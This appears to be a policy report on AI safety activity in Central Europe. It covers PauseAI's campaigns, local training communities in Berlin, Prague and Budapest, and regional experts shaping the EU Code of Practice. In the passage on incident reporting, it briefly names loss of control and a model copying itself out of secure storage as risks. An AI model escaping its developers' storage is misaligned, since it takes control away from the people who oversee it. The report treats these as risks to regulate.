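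A conditional treaty requires less than a ban, so the Dutch cabinet could reject a ban and still support the treaty. It has already said it wants to discuss stricter international rules with like-minded countries. But Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty would be effective only if the United States and China joined, and the Netherlands has little power to persuade either to do so.

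## PauseAI: from Utrecht to an international protest movement

Joep Meindertsma, who co-wrote one of Otto Barten's *TIME* articles, founded the protest movement PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Barten's Existential Risk Observatory mainly tries to inform the public about the danger from AI. PauseAI also tries to organise people, because its leaders think politicians who already worry about AI won't act until enough voters demand it. The movement has groups in more than 15 countries, and most of its activity is now outside the Netherlands.

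### Seven people outside Microsoft

Meindertsma ran a Dutch software company and had co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving citizens in political decisions. Like Barten, he became preoccupied with AI after hearing Nick Bostrom speak, and spent several years reading about AI safety. In 2023 he put his job on hold to start the movement, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.

PauseAI's name comes from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months. Meindertsma wanted the pause to last as long as it took to make AI safe.

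PauseAI held its first protest on 23 May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems, which gave all of them a reason to neglect safety (PauseAI, 2023). But the protesters called on governments to meet at a summit, arguing that no company would give up its competitive position voluntarily and that no country wanted to pause first.

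Seven people came to the protest. A journalist from *Politico* talked to them for half an hour and wrote an article that Meindertsma considered fair. Later protests got much less coverage. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), Meindertsma told the interviewer Spencer Greenberg that the story was no longer new, so PauseAI was putting more effort into recruiting.

### Which training would stop, and who would decide

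PauseAI (2024) set out the demand in detail. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty that created an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would have to approve each new training run above a certain size, for example a billion parameters, and each release of a model. It could allow a general model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, only if someone could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it met any one of three conditions:

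- it had more than 10^12 parameters
- its training took more than 10^25 operations
- its developers expected it to be more capable than GPT-4.

The second figure is also the AI Act's threshold, but the Act lets companies train models above it, while PauseAI would forbid the training until the company could guarantee safety. The billion-parameter example is so low that the developers of Apertus, the Swiss open model, would have needed the agency's permission to train its larger version, which has 70 times as many parameters. Existing models would remain legal, and so would new specialised systems such as those that look for cancer in medical images.

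The demand has changed several times:

| Date | What PauseAI asked for |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | A summit, and a pause until society is sufficiently prepared |
| October 2024 | A worldwide treaty against training models more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety can be guaranteed |
| February 2025 | A "temporary" pause on training the most powerful general systems |
| November 2026, German chapter | An agreement to pause the most powerful systems, which Germany would initiate with EU states and partners such as Britain |

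PauseAI (2025) no longer named GPT-4 in its headline demand, probably because many newer models had overtaken it. Both written proposals also urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately. By mid-2026 PauseAI's leaders had dropped this request and wrote that they were asking for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause".

### What would end the pause?

In 2024 Meindertsma wanted the pause to continue until AI was "provably safe", meaning that developers could guarantee mathematically, before releasing or even training a model, that it would not do certain very dangerous things. Greenberg doubted that such a guarantee was possible, because a model that can find security holes in its user's software can also find them in anyone else's, and it can't determine who wrote the code. Meindertsma agreed that this was a good point. He did not know how to build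 a provably safe system, or exactly how to define one.

Meindertsma suggested that experts could write a standard, and that democratic societies could then decide to resume development once they agreed that it was safe enough and settled who would own and control the result. When Greenberg said that AI companies might find this frustratingly vague, Meindertsma admitted that it was. He replied that governments can reverse a pause, but that creating a superhuman intelligence is irreversible.

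That is a good reason to accept some vagueness, but it doesn't make the pause temporary. The 2024 proposal says the alignment problem may be unsolvable and that, if so, nobody should ever train such systems. A government that signed up could therefore be agreeing to a permanent ban, and PauseAI would be more candid if it said so.

Meindertsma's main example of a danger was a model that could find unknown security holes so easily that attackers would exploit them before defenders could repair them. Two years later, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude Mythos over a similar concern.

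### A federation of volunteers

PauseAI began on Discord, an online chat service, where volunteers met in weekly calls and some later started groups in their own countries. It is now a federation of national chapters that adopt the same mission, public positions and code of conduct but decide nearly everything else themselves. The central team can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name.

Volunteers hand out flyers, hold protests and visit politicians. Supporters with less time can use Activoice, an online tool that helps them send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. In the first joint campaign, before the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, twelve chapters generated thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

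The German chapter is the most active in the region. Its co-leader, Benjamin Schmidt, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), he once thought a superior machine was at least 50 years away, but changed his mind about two years ago while working with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. To start a local group, a volunteer from the national team travels to the city and helps people there advertise and run their first event.

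By November 2026 the chapter had 15 local groups and had been in contact with more than 100 Bundestag offices since January, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). It also collected signatures from 153 professors, including the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Peter Scholze, on an appeal for an international AI safety agreement.

In Czechia, people who had attended PauseAI's February 2026 training conference in Brussels organised what PauseAI describes as the country's largest AI safety events of the year. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the European Parliament, hosted PauseAI's conference at the Parliament that February. In the Netherlands, Meindertsma helped organise the June 2023 petition for political control of AI.

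### Money, staff and turnout

PauseAI puts its total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk took in about five times as much in 2024 alone. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder. For most of its history PauseAI relied on volunteers and a couple of contractors. It now pays a chief executive, directors for organising and communications, and several organisers in individual countries.

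In June 2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October. It told donors that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned, which included opening chapters in Asia, where it had none.

Its protests have grown a great deal, though from almost nothing:

| Protest | Participants |
|---|---|
| Brussels, May 2023 | 7 |
| London, first British protest, 2023 | 2 |
| Largest protest up to April 2024 | About 20 |
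| London, February 2026 | About 300 |
| Berlin, 1 November 2026 | About 90 |
| PauseAI's largest rally, 21 November 2026 | About 1,000 |

The last figure comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Groups concerned with AI's present harms helped organise the London march in February, so not everyone there came to demand a pause.

Much of PauseAI's recent growth followed outside events. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, shortly after reports of AI agents hacking companies. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. PauseAI's leaders had expected a dramatic event to bring in crowds of newcomers and had planned for it. They thought only a movement that already had organisers and local groups could make use of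 them.

### The American organisation and the move from Utrecht

PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who previously worked on wild animal welfare, runs it from Berkeley and lobbies Congress. The similar names cause confusion, and people who follow both have criticised the international organisation for explaining so little about how they came to be separate. When the international organisation appealed for funds in 2026, one reader argued that nobody could evaluate it without understanding the American group's actions, and a staff member promised a fuller account.

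In December 2025, Meindertsma moved to the board of the international organisation and Maxime Fournes became its chief executive. Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years, unpaid, mostly building up the French chapter. That chapter was the first able to support itself, and has over 100 paying members and its own paid staff. The biggest protests have been in London. Meindertsma's original group started in Utrecht, but the movement depended from the beginning on events elsewhere, because the companies it wanted to stop were American and the lawmakers it first approached were in Brussels.

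### Could anyone verify a pause?

PauseAI's proposed methods overlap heavily with those in the Existential Risk Observatory's treaty and include rewards for whistleblowers. Scher (2025), who supports a ban, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work.

The problem would get worse during a long pause. Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After five years, a developer could get what once took 10^25 operations with

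10^25 ÷ 2^5 ≈ 3 × 10^23,

far below the line and much easier to hide. PauseAI's third condition, on expected capability, would still forbid such a model, but inspectors would have to find it first.

The 2024 proposal addresses this by suggesting limits on the publication of more efficient training methods and, if necessary, on progress in computer chips. It compares the publication limits to existing bans on illegal pornography. But even experts may not realise how much a new algorithm matters until others have built on it, whereas a censor can recognise illegal pornography on sight. PauseAI can therefore answer the objection about verification only by asking for much more control over research than its headline demand suggests.

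### Would a pause reward those who ignore it?

If the United States stopped and China continued, China could take the lead, so PauseAI argues that the same agreement must bind every major power. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as evidence that this is possible. These precedents are encouraging, but they were easier to achieve because industry found substitutes for CFCs and no army's strength depended on blinding lasers. A government that believes advanced AI will decide its economic and military future would be giving up far more by agreeing to stop.

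PauseAI's leaders accept that the incentives to keep developing AI are unusually strong, which is why they want a mass movement as well as diplomats. They also point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about existential risk, and that China added loss of control to its official list of AI risks in 2025. But PauseAI's method is weakest in China, one of the two countries that matter most, because it has no organised groups in Asia and Chinese leaders don't have to win competitive elections.

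Some countries might object to a pause even if they had no hope of leading the AI race. A commenter on *is pausing ai possible* argued that a pause would hurt the countries that expect to gain most from AI, many of them in the Global South, and that campaigners must take into account the harm of delaying its benefits. PauseAI's exemption for existing models and narrow medical systems partly addresses this objection, but a pause would still deny people the benefits of more capable general models. The commenter also put little weight on polls showing American support for a pause, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster.

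### Does protest put politicians off?

Politicians who prefer careful argument may not want to be associated with protesters. PauseAI's leaders reply that its protests are meant to show how many people care, while policy groups supply the detailed arguments. They avoid party politics and do not want PauseAI to become part of a general campaign against technology. According to PauseAI, the Green MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position at the conference in the European Parliament but asked for more public support.

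One sympathetic politician is weak evidence for the theory, but consistent with it. PauseAI also often falls short of the standard the theory implies. If a protest works by showing numbers, 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate may reassure a minister that few voters care. Activoice has a similar weakness. PauseAI's leaders argue that representatives take letters seriously because sending them takes time, yet the tool is designed to minimize that time.

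### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The 20-year-old suspect allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him and said none contained an explicit call to violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore told Goldman he had gone no further in the process of joining and had held no official role.

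Anybody could join the chat server, but members have to sign a code of conduct, so a user of the server was not necessarily a member. PauseAI forbids violence, and PauseAI US also rejects illegal civil disobedience. Elmore expelled two activists who favoured such tactics, and they founded a separate group, Stop AI, in 2024. Stop AI has also condemned the attack. PauseAI's leaders have since written that they will publicly break with anyone who advocates violence, and that responding slowly to such people could be catastrophic for the movement.

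Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, thinks formal rules do not address the problem. She argues that young, anxious people who constantly hear that extinction is imminent can become radicalised even if nobody tells them to be violent. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring peaceful critics could add to resentment.

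Weiss-Blatt identifies a real risk, but her argument would apply to any warning of a catastrophe, including a correct one. PauseAI can't drop its warning without giving up its purpose, but it can monitor its own channels and give frightened people something lawful to do. The suspect's messages show how hard monitoring is, because someone about to write to Congress could equally have written "it's time to actually act".

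### What has changed because of PauseAI?

PauseAI had asked for a summit, and Britain hosted one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There is no sign that PauseAI's handful of protesters influenced the decision to hold it.

A better candidate is the British chapter's letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which 60 politicians signed. *TIME* reported on the letter and revealed that Google had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed, but the timing alone can't establish that, and testing before release still falls short of the pause that PauseAI wants.

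PauseAI says its Brussels conference prompted Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, to suggest that the Code of Practice might one day restrict the development of models beyond certain capabilities. The Code does not yet include such a restriction.

German ministers have moved closer to PauseAI's position. In September 2026 the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, proposed an international supervisory body modelled on the IAEA, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration at the United Nations on controlling frontier models. PauseAI Deutschland welcomed both steps and demanded that action follow, but did not claim credit for either. It also noted that the British House of Commons had a cross-party bill to ban superintelligence, while the Bundestag had nothing similar.

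The British government's response that month seems to have been influenced instead by warnings from people inside the AI industry. On the day PauseAI UK protested in Downing Street, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said that the government should "heed the warnings" of those at the forefront of developing AI. Such warnings had also brought PauseAI many of its members.

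## Local communities in Berlin, Prague and other cities

PauseAI's local groups ask newcomers to protest or write to a politician. Other groups, often in the same cities, try to turn newcomers into researchers, policy advisers or organisers. They run courses and shared offices, mostly with volunteers and small grants.

### From a first talk to a job

A newcomer typically starts with a public talk or a lunch and then joins a reading course. AIS Collab Germany ran one in winter 2023 and summer 2024. Participants read about either alignment or governance for two to three hours a week, then discussed the material in small groups, mostly online. Someone who wants to continue can do a project, apply for a fellowship with a mentor, and then look for a job.

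Most participants stop before the project. In the first German round, weekly attendance fell from about 90 per cent to about 40 per cent by week eight. Fewer than five of the 63 participants submitted a project, and only two of 60 did in the second round. Projects were optional, and the organisers have since recommended making them compulsory. A finished project probably matters more than a course certificate to anyone choosing fellows or staff.

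Leon Lang in Amsterdam took most of these steps over several years, but Jessica Pu Wang became an organiser much faster. Wang, a mathematician at the technical university RWTH Aachen, founded Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) in January 2026 and at first funded it entirely herself (SAIGE, 2026). Within about two months, according to a supporter on the funding site Manifund, she had assembled a team of volunteers, found mentors for a training programme and attracted nearly 200 registrations for a launch event. The programme is online and lasts three months, and according to her funding appeal on Manifund, *Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)*, she timed it to fit German university terms, which differ from those of most other countries.

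SAIGE's first in-person event, *Talent Needs in AI Safety*, drew 85 people in Berlin on 28 April 2026. The speaker, Tilman Räuker, co-directs Pivotal Research, which runs fellowships that course graduates might apply for. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on new technologies, made Wang a fellow in 2026.

Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* (2026) claims that Germany previously "lacked a dedicated home for AI safety talent and research". That is an exaggeration, since Tübingen had safety researchers and AIS Collab Germany had a national course by the end of 2023. Wang's planned residential fellowship in Berlin would offer something newer by letting people take a further step without leaving Germany.

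### Berlin

AI Safety Berlin is a network of people who work in research, policy and community building. One of its hosts, Manuel Allgaier, previously built up effective altruism groups in Berlin and Germany with grants from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

AI Safety Berlin's usual event is a lunch during a day of coworking. Fifteen people came to *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace*, in Kreuzberg. A desk there cost €29.75 for the day, and the group paid for anyone who preferred not to. It has also rented desks at Machwerk, another shared office, and at the Cambridge Innovation Center (CIC). *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC* offered visitors free desks, a round of introductions, and a talk or workshop after lunch.

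Those desks are next to the Berlin Node, a research space that the Foresight Institute opened on 1 April 2026. In June, the Node's manager, Bradley Royes, wrote in *A Node Manager's Diary* that AI Safety Berlin would soon have nine resident desks. The two groups had lunch together every two weeks, and the Node also hosted SAIGE's first talk. A newcomer to any of the three therefore has a good chance of meeting people from the other two.

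Berlin's effective altruists had opened their own office earlier. The German fundraising organisation Effektiv Spenden rented 200 square metres in May 2021 and subsidised the space from its main budget, according to its *Introducing TEAMWORK*. Schulze later asked donors in *Teamwork* for $45,000, roughly $170 per desk per month, to keep about 22 desks free for professionals in 2025, and raised $1,868.

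Policy events draw much larger crowds than lunches. The evening with KIRA's Philip Fox drew 206 people to the Hertie School, a public policy university where a student group co-hosted the event. After 45 minutes of questions, the guests moved to tables where Fox, another *Europe 2031* co-author and people working in AI safety and policy led discussions. Many guests had probably come because of *Europe 2031*, a scenario mostly about European power, so the turnout is a poor measure of how many Berliners want to work on AI safety. But the event did bring students and policy professionals together with people who already do.

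The network also has links to policy and security work. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI* featured a speaker from a London campaign group. One of the Berlin organisers works with a task force on protecting AI companies from the strongest attackers, a problem KIRA also raised in its study of data centres.

### Prague

Prague's community grew out of a circle of effective altruists and rationalists, people who try to improve their reasoning and decisions and gather around websites such as LessWrong. It has had a shared space since 2016, at first in a teahouse. *Announcing the Prague Fall Season*, a 2022 invitation to spend the autumn in the city, put the community at about 20 people working full-time with organisations close to the movement and about a hundred in the wider circle.

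The organisers thought Prague's community was probably comparable to or larger than any other in continental Europe. A reader replied that a quick count in Berlin had found more than 30 people working full-time. Berlin has nearly three times as many inhabitants as Prague, so Prague's community was still large for its city. Both counts include people who work on causes other than AI.

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Prague research group on complex systems, founded Epistea with a few collaborators in 2019 to teach and study rationality. They held one experimental workshop before the pandemic stopped their plans, and most of the original staff moved on. In 2022 Irena Kotíková needed an organisation to receive grants for her own projects, so she and Kulveit rebuilt Epistea for this purpose, with her in charge.

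Epistea now lets other projects use its staff, premises and legal status. It has supported Kulveit's research group, a summer school on alignment and PIBBSS, a programme that draws on biology and the social sciences to understand intelligent behaviour. Epistea received a $186,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn for PIBBSS, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of PIBBSS*. Researchers with a donor can therefore start a project without first setting up a charity. When Epistea relaunched, however, it had no long-term funder and relied on project money and fees.

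Its most visible project was Fixed Point, a five-storey house in the Vinohrady district. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space Fixed Point* described up to 50 desks, a room for 60 people, a guesthouse with ten beds, a gym and a garden. Membership in 2023 cost €880 a month, including lunches, with discounts for students and people on unstable incomes. Fifty members paying full price would have brought in €528,000 a year. Epistea was still looking for a donor so that it could keep offering discounts after an initial period of subsidy.

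The house opened for the Prague Fall Season, twelve weeks in 2022 when the organisers brought as many events and visitors as possible to the city. They hoped 30 to 60 people would stay for longer and a few hundred would visit briefly. The house had 350 visitors. Some got a residency of up to three months that covered travel and included a stipend and a desk.

One reader of the invitation worried that cities would spend donors' money competing for the same people. The seasonal format partly addresses this concern, since visitors could go home afterwards with new contacts. The leader of a small group far from any centre had applied for that reason. Czechia also gave visas to some people from Eastern Europe and Asia who struggled to get them for Britain or the United States.

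In 2023 the residency ran from 18 September to 25 November and focused on rationality. Epistea's *New wind in rationality's sails* (2023) argued that many problems with powerful AI depend on how clearly people think, especially in groups. This is plausible, but the effect of a rationality programme on AI safety is even harder to measure than that of a technical course.

The Human-Aligned AI Summer School focuses more on research. It is a four-day course for doctoral students, working researchers and talented students who already understand current machine learning. A month before it started, the fifth school still had places and extra money for people who needed financial support (Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2025)). The programme for 13 to 16 July 2026 covered how well the classic arguments for AI risk had held up against a decade of evidence, the training methods that companies now use,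 ways to understand what happens inside a model, and the Prague group's own subject, the alignment of whole systems of people, institutions and AIs (Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026)).

Czech organisers also recruit younger people. FABRIC, based in Czechia, runs camps where talented young people discuss rationality. Kulveit directed another camp, PAIR (2026), in 2023 and 2024. Prague can therefore offer someone a camp, a summer school, a desk and a research group, all connected through a few people. These connections make it easy to pass promising newcomers along, but a few departures could do a lot of damage. Berlin's groups overlap less and are close to the ministries.

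### Budapest, Groningen, Zurich and Warsaw

In autumn 2022 one organiser in Budapest taught a pilot course to about ten people from the local effective altruism community, then launched Budapest AI Safety in February 2023. The group became AI Safety Hungary a year later, and by the end of 2024 it had five staff, equivalent to about 2.2 full-time posts. Volunteers taught most of the courses.

*Growing together* (2025), by EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary, describes several efforts that failed. The organisers suspended monthly meetups at the end of 2023 because so few people came. They concluded that in-person lectures brought in too few course participants to be worth the time, and that a policy hackathon had also been a poor use of time. Two students at a technical university tried to start an effective altruism group, but it went dormant after one course.

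The organisers had more success with advertising on social media, and in September 2024 they launched an agency, Amplify, to run such advertising for other organisations. By January it had worked with about 40. Hungary's contribution so far has been mostly this kind of recruitment and teaching. At the end of 2024, AI Safety Hungary was still looking for a part-time technical lead to help develop local research talent (AI Safety Hungary's *AIS Hungary is hiring a part-time Technical Lead* (2024)).

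The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) tries to combine study with research. Its groups meet every two weeks for about two hours, in cafés or offices. Some mainly read and others work on projects, and the results can range from a blog post to a publication. AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups* notes that the groups have no affiliation with the University of Groningen. Students can therefore start a group quickly, but they don't automatically get a supervisor or credit towards a degree.

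Zurich has both employers and the research that the other two lack, so a local community there has less to provide for people entering the field. Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw University of Technology co-wrote the original paper on emergent misalignment, one of the region's most influential results. The paper was a collaboration across several countries, and it doesn't by itself give a student in Warsaw a local group to join.

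### Who pays

Most of the larger grants come from Open Philanthropy:

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FABRIC, Czechia | $1,436,000 over two years | Rationality camps |
| Epistea, Prague | $326,630 | A 2025 conference on the theory of alignment |
| AI Safety Hungary | $22,450 | Seminars, career advice and fellowship support |

The figures are from Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC General Support*, Longterm Wiki's *Epistea* and Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hungary*. The Hungarian organisers also had money from other parts of the effective altruism movement for salaries and groups, so the gap between Prague and Budapest is smaller than it appears in the table, though still large.

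The Centre for Effective Altruism approved every application Allgaier made for Berlin and Germany between 2019 and 2022. Allgaier was grateful but found it uncomfortable that an organisation serving about 500 active people depended on a single foundation, whose constraints might not match Germany's. Small groups have few alternatives. The Long-Term Future Fund was one, but it no longer accepts applications, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs people to a new Transformative AI Fund.

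### Do the courses change careers?

Organisers can count applicants and finishers easily enough. The table covers the German course and the Hungarian introductory course.

| Course | Applied | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, winter 2023 | 118 | 63 | 30 |
| Germany, summer 2024 | 83 | 60 | 38 |
| Hungary, autumn 2023 | 38 | 26 | 16 |
| Hungary, spring 2024 | 72 | 32 | 17 |
| Hungary, summer 2024 | 132 | no data | 22 |
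| Hungary, autumn 2024 | 136 | 30 | 14 |

Hungarian applications more than tripled within a year, helped by advertising and a shorter application form, but fewer people finished in the last round than in the first. The advertising may still have been worthwhile, because the teachers marked 23 of the people it brought in as promising, though that is only their opinion. EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary attribute most of their impact to a small number of very talented people who moved into jobs in the field. If they are right, average completion rates don't capture most of that impact.

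It is much harder to find out what participants would have done without the course. About half of those who answered the first German survey said they would not have engaged with AI safety, but only 18 people replied. About a quarter said so in the second, which had only 8 replies. That makes roughly 11 people out of the 123 who had started. Keen participants are also more likely to fill in a survey, and nobody can be sure what they would otherwise have done.

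AIS Collab Germany estimates that organisers and moderators spent nine or ten hours for each person who finished the course. If the survey answers hold for all finishers, the course took 20 to 40 hours of work for each one who would otherwise have stayed away. That is a good use of time if even a few of them go on to do useful work. About a quarter of participants said they planned a career in the field, but the course has published no figures on how many have started one.

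The organisers of a larger international course have tracked participants' actual jobs. Of 342 people who took the course in 2022, 18 were already working on AI safety more or less full-time, and 123 were doing so at follow-up. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to. The course may have helped them do so sooner, but many would probably have moved into the field anyway. The other 20 are better evidence that the course changed people's careers, although the release of ChatGPT that year could have changed their plans even without the course.

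The Hungarian organisers ask a similar question about conferences. They think 16 of the 18 people from their community who went to an effective altruism conference in Berlin in September 2024 would not have gone if the Hungarian groups hadn't existed. For a London conference that May, they put the figure at about 3 of 12. These are the organisers' own guesses, but they do account for people who would have gone anyway.

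Comparing participants with applicants who didn't get a place would be more convincing than another survey. The German course had become international by spring 2025, when it accepted 312 of 372 applicants. The organisers could check what happened to the other 60, but if they rejected the weakest candidates, those people would have been less likely to find jobs anyway. Drawing lots among equally good applicants would solve that problem, but it would sometimes mean rejecting someone the field could have used.

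## How people, research and proposals reach Brussels and London

Some of the region's most influential work on AI safety has been done through institutions outside it. The European Commission supervises the most capable models from Brussels, and Britain's AI Security Institute in London calls itself the largest government team studying what such models can do. People from the region have helped write the rules in Brussels and a widely read scientific report in London. Some have moved to London permanently, and British money now funds research in Tübingen.

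### Who wrote the safety chapter

In autumn 2024 the AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* lists six from the region: three Germans, a German-Italian, an Austrian and a Dutchwoman. Alexander Peukert, a German law professor in Frankfurt, co-chaired the work on copyright. The other five co-wrote the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has nine authors.

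Matthias Samwald, who studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament until 2019, chaired the group on how companies manage risk internally. Daniel Privitera of KIRA was a vice-chair of the group on technical safeguards, under Yoshua Bengio. The other two vice-chairs from the region were Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alexander Zacherl, a systems designer.

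Only Samwald and Privitera were working in the region at the time. Schaake and Reuel were at Stanford, and Zacherl had helped build the technical research team at the British institute. The Commission wanted geographical diversity among the chairs, so their nationalities may have helped them, but they gained much of their experience outside the region.

The chairs also had to consider many other people's views. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting, and the AI Office received almost 430 submissions. The resulting joint text doesn't show which author proposed which clause.

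### What the chapter requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which contains ten commitments. A company that signs has to go through four steps before it releases a model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. These always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
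2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
3. It compares the results with limits it has already defined, leaving a safety margin.
4. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts again. Until the risk is acceptable, it may not go ahead.

The limits are usually "tiers" of ability. In an invented example, a model in the first tier for cyberattacks could help a beginner use known attack software, and one in the second could find new flaws in operating systems by itself. The company has to define at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, plan the safeguards that tier would require, and estimate when the model will reach it, which makes the company less likely to be surprised by its own model.

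By the time the model goes on sale, the company must give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release it. It must also report serious incidents in which its model played a part. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the model's involvement:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
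| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would presumably fall under the five-day rule, but a company that is slow to notice what its model has done would still report late.

The chapter's main weakness is that each company sets its own limits, so a company with lax limits could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. In the chapter's defence, there are no agreed numerical limits for these risks, and a written justification at least gives the AI Office something specific to challenge.

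The security rules also fall short of the protection against foreign state hackers that KIRA later recommended for German data centres. Companies must protect their models against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The chapter doesn't list states among the attackers, although it requires companies to consider "other expected threat actors".

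### Advice that the Commission has only partly followed

When the Commission published the Code, the chapter's nine authors issued a statement on what else had to happen. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models. The Commission is now reviewing the threshold.

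They also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act altogether. They cited the British institute as an example, which had its own head-hunters, paid technical staff well above normal government rates and sent recruiters to California. Zacherl had helped to build its research team, and another of the authors, Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Canadian, had co-founded the institute as an adviser to a British minister.

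The safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office has grown more slowly than hoped. In an article on the Office's staffing, Pisonero Hernández (2026) reported in June that the unit had just over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

### The scientific panel

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, and to alert the Office to systemic risks. *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office* (Michely, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had applied. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can extend, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel.

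The European Commission lists eight panel members from Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Czechia, and seven from Austria, Poland, Slovakia and Hungary. Together, these 15 members make up a quarter of the panel.

The members' nationality is a poor guide to where they work, though. At least three work in Tübingen, but Sahar Abdelnabi is listed for Egypt, Maksym Andriushchenko for Ukraine and the law professor Michèle Finck for Luxembourg. A fourth member, Zhijing Jin, who is listed for China, divides her work between Toronto and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, according to ELLIS (2026). Germany's three places went to Judith Simon, Mario Fritz and Marius Hobbhahn. Fritz, who supervised Abdelnabi's doctorate, is at CISPA in Saarbrücken, and Hobbhahn left Tübingen for London.

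Several members had already worked on questions the panel now faces. Samwald worked on the Code's safety chapter before joining the panel, and MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026) describes his panel appointment as building directly on the earlier one. Daniel Paleka, listed for Croatia, worked on consistency checks with Florian Tramèr's group in Zurich.

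On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, on how well developers can monitor models, and on AI that improves AI. Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko study closely related problems, so their research can reach regulators without first going through a think tank. The Commission has published the meeting's subjects but no results, and it is too early to say whether the panel has changed how the AI Office treats any model.

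The panel also has a potential conflict of interest. Hobbhahn and the Austrian member Charlotte Stix work for Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the panel may have to warn the AI Office about those companies. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, which helps outsiders judge such conflicts. Excluding everyone who works with AI companies would leave the panel with fewer people who have tested an unreleased model.

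### The British government's scientific report

People in the region have contributed to a British project mainly through the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned the report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the AI Security Institute provides part of its secretariat. Privitera was already the report's lead writer when the Commission made him a vice-chair for the Code. He advised Bengio on the 2026 edition from February to July 2025, while both were also finishing the Code.

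The 2026 edition names 33 writers besides Bengio. Three of them worked in Germany or the Netherlands: Philip Fox of KIRA, Lucia Velasco of Maastricht University, and Andriushchenko, who led a chapter. Bernhard Schölkopf of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Schaake were senior advisers.

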